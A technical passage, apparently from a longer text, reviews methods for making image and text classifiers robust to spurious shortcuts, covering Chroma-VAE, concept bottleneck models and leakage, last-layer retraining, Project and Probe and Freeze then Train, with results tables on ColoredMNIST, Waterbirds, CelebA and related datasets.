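Yang and colleagues turned the tendency of narrow layers to keep shortcuts into a way of removing them. Their method, Chroma-VAE, uses a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which compresses an image into a short list of noisy numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It works in two stages:

1. They split the list into two parts and train a classifier on the first part only, together with the autoencoder. The decoder uses both parts. The first part tends to record the shortcut because that helps the classifier, and the second records much of what else the decoder needs.
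2. They discard this classifier, freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on the second part.

For ColoredMNIST, the first part had 8 numbers and the second had 24. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | In distribution | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.8 | 17.8 |
| Trained on all the numbers of an ordinary VAE | 89.7 | 11.4 |
| Chroma-VAE, first part | 89.0 | 14.5 |
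| Chroma-VAE, second part | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| Trained on black-and-white digits | 60.8 | 65.6 |

The second part gave nearly the same accuracy in both tests, close to the 75 percent that perfect digit recognition would give. Its accuracy was also higher than that of a classifier trained on digits without colour. One likely reason is that the best classifier for the second part took a vote among many similar training examples, which works well even when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

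The ordinary VAE in the second row also has to represent the whole image in compressed form, but this didn't prevent the shortcut. The improvement came from separating colour from the rest. Stronger compression made Chroma-VAE worse. Multiplying the penalty on information by 10 lowered accuracy with reversed colours to 62.8 percent, and multiplying the penalty by 100 lowered accuracy to 49.4 percent. Accuracy in distribution fell equally, so the second part was losing information about shape, not regaining information about colour.

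How the numbers are split also matters. When the first part had three quarters of them, it encoded both colour and shape, which left little for the second classifier to use.

The next table shows results on harder tasks, again in percent. In the first three, the artefact matched the label in every training example.

| Task | Artefact | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Chroma-VAE, average | Chroma-VAE, worst group |
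|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Gender | 64.2 | 29.4 | 82.0 | 54.4 |
| Attractiveness | Smile | 62.5 | 21.5 | 66.9 | 53.1 |
| Coat or dress | Digit beside it | 50.4 | 0.6 | 78.5 | 73.8 |
| Pneumonia | Source of the X-ray | 85.0 | 10.3 | 59.9 | 57.8 |

As in the film reviews, the labels can't be used to tell the artefact from the concept when there are no conflicting examples. Chroma-VAE works here because it assumes that the feature a narrow classifier picks first is the wrong one. If someone wanted to sort the coloured digits by colour, the method would remove the feature they wanted. It therefore relies on outside knowledge that the artefact is simpler or more predictive than the concept.

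The X-ray task resembles the hospital shortcuts described earlier. The 20,000 training scans came from two collections in roughly equal numbers, with 90 percent of one labelled negative for pneumonia and 90 percent of the other labelled positive. Chroma-VAE raised accuracy in the worst group from 10.3 to 57.8 percent, but its average accuracy was only 59.9 percent, compared with about 50 for guessing. It largely stopped using the source of the scan, but it was also poor at detecting pneumonia. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder not capturing X-rays well enough to preserve all the signs of disease.

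They also warn that some artefacts take a lot of information to encode. The background of a Waterbirds picture, for example, may not fit into a small part of the representation. Yet *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) found the Waterbirds background by looking for individual numbers in the VAE's representation that differ between classes and predict the label. In its experiments, a person had to inspect only the top three numbers to find a shortcut. Whether the background shows water is a single bit, even if the whole background takes many more. But finding one number that reveals the water is easier than removing all information about it from the others.

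A later method, from *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), adds noise to selected parts of the representation instead of splitting it. The paper reports accuracy of at least 70 percent on colour-shifted digits, however closely colour matched the label in training. Ordinary training fell to 0 percent when the match was perfect. When colour was uninformative, the method lowered in-distribution accuracy from 74 to 69 percent.

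### A bottleneck of bird attributes

Designers can specify what information passes through a bottleneck instead of limiting how much. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to predict a list of named concepts first, and then the label from those predictions alone. For bird photographs, the list had 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the label was one of 200 species.

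They trained the two steps in three ways. In the *independent* version, the second step learns to predict species from the true attributes. In the *sequential* version, it learns from the attributes that the first step predicts. The *joint* version trains both steps together.

TravelingBirds is a dataset for testing resistance to shortcuts. Each species has its own type of background, which changes between training and testing. For example, all robins might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in testing. The table gives the percentage of birds that each model assigned to the wrong species. The models in the first column were trained and tested on the original photographs.

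| Model | Original photographs | Shifted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The concept models did slightly worse on the original photographs but 13 to 15 points better after the shift. The benefit came from training their layer of 112 numbers to match named attributes. Width can't explain it, because the standard model had a layer of the same size. Removing that layer from the standard model made almost no difference on the original photographs (17.3 against 17.5 percent).

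Koh and colleagues explain the result by noting that species share attributes. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds and no single background predicts them well. The full set of backgrounds still predicts every attribute perfectly in the training data, because the background determines the species and Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore learn the list of backgrounds that go with black wings, but it is less likely to, because that rule is much more complex than "sky means robin". After the shift, the models still got the species wrong about half the time. They got about 7 percent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3 percent on the original photographs.

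They stress that an arbitrary list of concepts would not necessarily help. A list can even include the artefact. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested a concept model on photographs in which beds usually appeared with cats during training and with dogs during testing. "Cat" was one of the concepts, and removing it from a linear model lowered accuracy on beds to zero. Naming the concepts made the shortcut easy to find, but without retraining, the model could not recognize beds from the remaining concepts.

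Concept labels can also save training examples. For a simple linear case with very many examples, Koh and colleagues proved that the excess error of the independent version, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((*k*/*d*) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where *k* is the number of concepts, *d* is the width of the input, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 4,096 numbers and concepts a tenth as noisy as the label, the ratio is at most 0.09. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the limit rises to 0.5. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts, a concept model matched the standard one with about a quarter of the data. The result concerns data from the same distribution, so it supports using concepts when labels are few but says nothing about artefacts.

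### Information hidden in concept values

A concept model usually passes on a continuous number for each concept, which can also carry other information. Suppose a model of the film reviews has a number for "praises the acting". If a review praises the acting, the number is 3 when the review ends in a full stop and 1 when it doesn't. If a review doesn't praise the acting, the number is −1 with a full stop and −3 without. The concept's accuracy is perfect because the sign always matches the concept, but the exact value also reveals whether there is a full stop. Researchers call such extra information *leakage*.

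Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure it as

I(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

the reduction in uncertainty about the label *y* from seeing the model's numbers *ĉ* when one already knows the true concepts *c*. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both. In artificial data, estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, and they suggest that a smaller bottleneck may leak more. But they constructed the leaky numbers themselves instead of training a model to produce them, so the difference could come from the way they generated the data or from the estimator.

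Makonnen and colleagues call leakage an instance of shortcut learning, but the two can occur separately. The leaked information might be a genuine feature of the bird that the list omits, and a shortcut can run through a named concept, as it did in the bed classifier. Their measure can also miss a shortcut completely. If the true concepts determine the opinion in all 200 film reviews, H(*y* | *c*) is zero and so is the measured leakage, even if the model's numbers encode the full stop and the classifier relies on it.

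Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from the design. Training requires each number to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the number from encoding other information. In one test, the task was to recognize an object's shape using concepts for other properties, such as colour and size. A standard concept model was 99.9 percent accurate, while two versions that limit what passes from the concept numbers to the final prediction reached only 24.2 percent. The standard model had therefore passed nearly all the information about shape through numbers meant to represent other properties.

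They penalise the difference between each number and a fixed value for its concept, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the film-review example, this would push both 3 and 1 towards 3 and so erase the information about the full stop. On the shape task, the strongest penalty removed all the measurable leakage about the object's horizontal position, which the list of concepts omitted, and accuracy fell to 24.9 percent. On bird photographs with an incomplete list of attributes, there was little leakage to remove. The standard concept model reduced uncertainty about the omitted attributes by 3.8 percent. The strongest penalty lowered this to 2.4 percent and reduced species accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 percent.

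Even a model without leakage can use a shortcut to predict the concepts. Suppose every favourable training review praises the acting and ends in a full stop, and no unfavourable one does either. A number that is 3 when the review ends in a full stop and −3 otherwise then predicts the concept perfectly and incurs no penalty. Almudévar and colleagues measured what the numbers contain, but did not test the models on data where relying on an artefact gives the wrong label.

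A swap test has the same gap. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several models separately and combined the concept detector of one with the classifier of another. The combination should fail if each model encodes hidden information in its own way. On bird photographs with full concept labels, accuracy fell by less than one point. On an artificial task, as they reduced the importance of concept labels in training, the original models stayed almost perfectly accurate, while the accuracy of the swapped ones fell to chance. The test can reveal hidden information that each model encodes differently, but two detectors that both identify black wings from the background would pass it.

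### When leaked information is useful

The list of concepts is usually incomplete, and removing all leakage then lowers accuracy. Some newer models therefore add a deliberate route for other information, such as a longer list of numbers for each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that this route causes problems on unfamiliar inputs. They added noise to bird photographs and then corrected the predicted concepts by hand. With every concept corrected, a plain concept model was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because each correction replaces the model's number with a constant. A model with the extra route was still much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones, because the information it leaked was still distorted.

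Their own model, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when its prediction of a concept is uncertain. It multiplies that information by 1 − H(*p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of the concept and H is the uncertainty in bits. The factor is 0.92 for *p* = 0.99 and 0 for *p* = 0.5. This suits noise, which makes predictions uncertain. It would probably help less against an artefact like the full stop, because a familiar artefact can lead to confident but wrong predictions.

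*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is *benign*. Benign leakage must supply information about the label that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in its own part of the representation so that people can still correct that concept. To encourage this, training also rewards the model for predicting the right label after every concept has been set to its true value.

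In the main example, a model restricted to 22 bird concepts was 47.6 percent accurate, while one with 500 additional unnamed numbers and the new training was 73.3 percent accurate. The larger model still used the concepts in much the same way. On average, 4.3 of the five numbers that most influenced its prediction of a species were also in the restricted model's top five for that species. Without the new training, only 2.0 were.

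Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks. They matter a lot when choosing between the two bird models, though, because the 500 unnamed numbers can encode the background as easily as the missing attributes, and both would raise accuracy on ordinary photographs. Testing the two models on TravelingBirds would show how much of the 26-point gain remains when the background changes.

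## Keeping the large representation and refitting the classifier

One can keep the whole representation instead of narrowing it, and train a new classifier on examples where the artefact no longer predicts the label. This works only if the representation still encodes the intended concept. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that it often does, even in networks that rely heavily on a shortcut.

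A pretrained ResNet-50 was fine-tuned separately on three versions of Waterbirds, which differed in how often the background matched the bird. Each network was tested on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
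| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any conflicting images, yet it recognized birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds (95.5 percent). Its errors on ordinary images therefore came from the weight it gave to the background. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a strong background score could outweigh the bird's score.

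Pretraining on ordinary photographs probably helped, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from random weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the artefact and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label during training, the networks misclassified every image in at least one group where the two conflicted. Even so, a new linear classifier could often identify the lower picture from the networks' final features.

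This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a network trained only to tell 0 from 1 produced features that worked about as well for two of the three kinds of lower picture. When the artefact agrees with the label in every training example, the new classifier may therefore depend on general-purpose features rather than anything the original network learned about the concept. When 1 or 5 percent of the training examples conflicted with the artefact, the original networks' features worked better than the 0-versus-1 network's for all three kinds.

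### A new last layer from 500 images

*Last-layer retraining* trains a network in the ordinary way and discards its final layer. It then fits a new linear classifier to the network's representation of a separate set of examples, in which all groups are the same size. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fitting on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights.

For Waterbirds, the new classifier was trained on about 500 images with 2,048 numbers per image, so it could generally have fitted any labels. Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights to limit overfitting set many weights to exactly zero and raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7 to 92.9 percent. Using fewer of the numbers therefore helped, but refitting without the penalty gave most of the improvement over the original network.

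| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, retrained | Average, original | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the artefact is a mention of a demographic group. On all four datasets, the results were within about 3 points of group DRO's, which needs group labels for every training example. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for this problem.

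A few hundred balanced images are enough to reweight existing features but not to learn new ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6 percent. The existing features also have to be good, since without pretraining, a new last layer reached only 53.9 percent.

### Balanced groups and unseen examples

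Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining improved worst-group accuracy in their experiments only when the new examples were better balanced across groups than the training data. Some earlier work had reported that last-layer retraining helps even when the new examples are as unbalanced as the training data.

They also explain why some methods work without group labels. One of these, Automatic Feature Reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

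e^(−γ*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with *p* = 0.95. If the network relies on a shortcut, the conflicting examples tend to have low values of *p*, so the weights partly balance the groups. But there must be some conflicting examples to begin with.

Whether the network has already trained on these examples also matters. In CelebA, reusing training images for the new layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7 percent, compared with 88.3 percent for unseen images. A likely reason is the memorization that You et al. studied. If the network has memorized a conflicting image, it represents that image differently from new images in the same group.

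Kirichenko and colleagues tested a way around this problem. They removed conflicting groups from the network's training data and used them only to train the last layer. On CelebA, the original network scored only 21.7 percent in the worst group, but retraining the last layer raised this to 89.0 percent. On three of the four datasets, saving the conflicting examples for the last layer worked better than using them in both stages. When there are very few such examples, it may therefore be better to keep them out of the network's training.

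### Features that mix the concept with the artefact

A new last layer can't always separate the artefact from the concept. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied images that combine a digit, the artefact, with a photograph of an object, the concept. They replaced either the digit or the photograph with one from another image and measured how much the network's output changed. The object accounted for 69.9 percent of the total effect in the original network and 81.6 percent after last-layer retraining, compared with 95.6 percent in a network trained without the artefact.

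They attribute much of the remaining reliance on the digit to pooling, in which the network averages each feature over all positions in the image. Their method learns which positions to emphasize before averaging, again from balanced examples, and raised the object's share to 95.2 percent. This approach suits these images because the digit and the object occupy separate parts of them. It would probably help less with a hospital's stain, which covers the whole tile.

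Removing the artefact from the representation is also difficult. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds with a frozen ResNet-50 in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). The table shows how different ways of selecting information affected a linear classifier trained on the original, unbalanced images.

| Information available to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
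|---|---|
| All 2,048 numbers | 60.2% |
| 20 principal components | 51.3% |
| The 100 numbers that depend most on the bird's pixels | 67.7% |
| The bird part of a learned linear transformation | 78.7% |
| 20 principal components of that bird part | 81.7% |

The transformation learned to separate bird from background using labels for both. A classifier trained on all 2,048 numbers, but with balanced backgrounds, reached 82.9 percent. Balancing the backgrounds therefore worked about as well as the best method of removing the background, without reducing the representation's width.

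### Project and Probe

Balanced examples may be very scarce. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Project and Probe*, adapt a classifier using as little as one labelled example per class from the new setting. They call the new setting the target and the original, plentiful data the source. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute embeddings with a frozen pretrained network, which gives 1,024 numbers per image in their main experiments.
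2. On the source data, find the direction that best predicts the label, then the best one at right angles to it, and so on up to *d* directions.
3. On the target data, fit a linear classifier that uses only the positions along these *d* directions.

Yoo and Skapars did the opposite in their search for deception components. They used test labels to choose directions and the original data to learn the weights.

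The number of directions involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Let *w* be the weights of the best linear classifier for the target, *w*_d the part of *w* that lies within the chosen directions, and *M* the number of target examples. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the error above that of the best classifier is at most

|*w* − *w*_d| + (√*d* + *c*)/√*M*,

where *c* depends on how certain the guarantee must be. The first term is the bias, which comes from useful directions that the method left out. The second is the variance, which comes from estimating the weights with few examples. Going from 16 directions to 1,024 makes √*d* eight times as large, so offsetting the increase takes about 64 times as many labels.

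The earlier film review example shows how a shift creates bias. One number was ±1 for opinion and another was ±3 for the full stop, and the probe weighted them in the ratio 1 to 3. That single direction is ideal for further reviews from the two websites, so the bias is zero. For newspaper reviews, only opinion is useful, and the part of the ideal weights that lies outside this direction has √(1 − 1/10), or 95 percent, of their length.

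A second direction, with weights in the ratio 3 to −1, would remove this bias. But every training review scores zero on it (3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0), so nothing in the source data favours it over thousands of other directions. Project and Probe therefore needs the concept to help predict the source labels in a way that the earlier directions don't already capture.

### More directions for larger shifts

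Chen and colleagues compared 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 directions. On Waterbirds and CelebA, one direction was enough when the artefact still matched the label in the target data. When the artefact conflicted with the label in every target example, accuracy was highest with many directions and many labels. Similarly, on artificial data described by 20 numbers, one direction was enough without a shift, but all 20 worked best under a severe shift.

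The next table compares Project and Probe with a standard probe on target data with balanced groups. Chen and colleagues chose the number of directions separately for each case.

| Target examples per class | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Project and Probe | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 60.1% | 77.4% |
| 8 | 86.8% | 94.2% | 66.3% | 78.2% |
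| 32 | 90.4% | 94.1% | 72.3% | 79.4% |
| 128 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 78.4% | 81.8% |

The advantage shrinks with more labels, as the variance term predicts. With 32 examples per class from the conflicting groups alone, the standard probe was slightly better on both datasets. However, accuracy on those groups doesn't show whether a classifier uses the concept, because the background still predicts the label there, in reverse, and a classifier can learn that water means landbird.

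Much of Project and Probe's advantage with few labels probably comes from the source labels, which the standard probe didn't use. A classifier trained only on the source data scored 86.1 percent on balanced Waterbirds, more than the standard probe with two target examples per class. D-BAT and DivDis also use source labels, along with unlabelled target data. With two target labels per class, they came within about 2 points of Project and Probe on Waterbirds and matched it on CelebA.

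The label counts also exclude the extra labelled target data that Chen and colleagues used to choose the number of directions and other settings. They acknowledge that choosing these settings without such data is an open problem.

### Classifiers on earlier layers

The last layer may not be the best layer for reading the concept. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, trained linear probes on earlier layers of frozen networks. In one set of experiments, they trained the probes only on each network's original training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNets.

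| Dataset | Probe on the last representation | Probe on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA, with several artefacts | 20.8% | 46.0% |

One possible reason is that memorization affects earlier layers less. For the conflicting groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, the last representation placed test images farther from training images of the same group, relative to the distances among the training images. Earlier layers showed much less of this separation. Width probably doesn't explain the advantage, because Uselis and Oh found similar results after controlling for width.

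The advantage was smaller when the probes could also learn from many shifted examples. On Waterbirds it almost disappeared, as probes reached 94.0 percent on the layer just before the last representation and 93.9 percent on the last representation. Vision transformers also gained little on the three datasets tested this way, with changes between −0.2 and 1.3 points.

The probes in the table were trained without conflicting examples, but Uselis and Oh used shifted validation data to choose the layer, and the best layer varied between datasets. Someone without such data could use the layer just before the last representation, which did better than the last one on all three datasets and scored 86.7 percent on Waterbirds.

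### When training weakens the concept

Retraining the last layer can fail if the network has learned to favour the artefact in its representation. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that this depends on which feature matches the training labels more closely. In their linear model, the concept predicts the label with an error of variance *c*², and the artefact reflects the label with noise of variance *s*². The best predictor for the training data then gives the concept a share of

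α = *s*² / (*c*² + *s*²)

and the artefact the rest. Suppose the representation keeps only this one mixture. In the new setting, the artefact part is pure noise. Dividing the mixture by α restores the concept to full strength, but it also multiplies the noise by (1 − α)/α, or *c*²/*s*². The total error becomes

*c*² + (*c*²/*s*²)² × *s*² = *c*² × (1 + *c*²/*s*²).

The lowest possible error is *c*². If *c* is half of *s*, the error after refitting is within 25 percent of this minimum, but if *c* is twice *s*, it is five times the minimum. A smaller rescaling can reduce the damage but also weakens the concept. Ye and colleagues prove that for wider representations too, the error after refitting is close to the minimum when *c* is much smaller than *s*, and can be far above it when *c* is much larger.

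To test this, they mislabelled some of the Waterbirds images. Their own method takes principal components of the pretrained features, without using labels, and freezes them. It then trains the remaining features as usual and refits the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting, with groups defined only by background.

| Features | Correct labels | 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
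| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| Freeze then Train | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| Frozen principal components only | 93.2% | 93.1% |

With correct labels, training on Waterbirds improved the features slightly. With 10 percent wrong labels, the background matched the labels better than the bird did, and training made the features worse than the pretrained ones. Just Train Twice, which emphasizes misclassified examples, did worse still, at 78.6 percent. Some of those examples have wrong labels, so emphasizing them trains the network to reproduce the errors.

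Reducing the Freeze then Train features to 64 principal components hardly changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which was 93.1 percent with the full set and 93.2 percent after the reduction. In Darbinyan and colleagues' experiment, reducing the features to 20 components lowered accuracy by about 9 points. The two experiments used different features and numbers of components, but Freeze then Train also fitted the final classifier on balanced data, while Darbinyan and colleagues used unbalanced data. The number of components may matter much less once the examples separate the concept from the artefact.

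### Finding or making conflicting examples

All these methods need conflicting examples, either to train the classifier or to choose its settings. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that many evaluations assume full knowledge of the relevant groups in the validation data, but in practice nobody may have noticed the artefact. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) trains linear probes with estimated group labels, so nobody has to label the groups, but it still needs varied examples.

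*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) estimates how many examples are needed to rule out coincidences. If a yes-or-no feature is random, the chance that it has the same value in all *n* positive examples is 2^(1−*n*). With 10 positives, about 8 of 4,096 independent features would do so by chance. With 20, the expected number is below 0.01. Doubling the width requires only one more positive example to keep this number the same. The estimate is optimistic for probes, which can combine many features, and it doesn't apply to artefacts such as the full stop.

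If no conflicting examples exist, people can sometimes make them. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images that combined objects with random backgrounds. This improved accuracy on objects without a background and on objects pasted onto paintings. For the film reviews, one could add or delete the final full stop at random and keep the labels, since punctuation doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. Making such examples requires knowing about the artefact.

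When the artefact is unknown, unlabelled data from the new setting can help. D-BAT and DivDis train several classifiers that fit the original labels but disagree on the new data. On newspaper reviews, for example, one classifier might rely on the full stop and another on the opinion. They would disagree on every unfavourable review, so a person could label just one of those to find out which classifier to keep.
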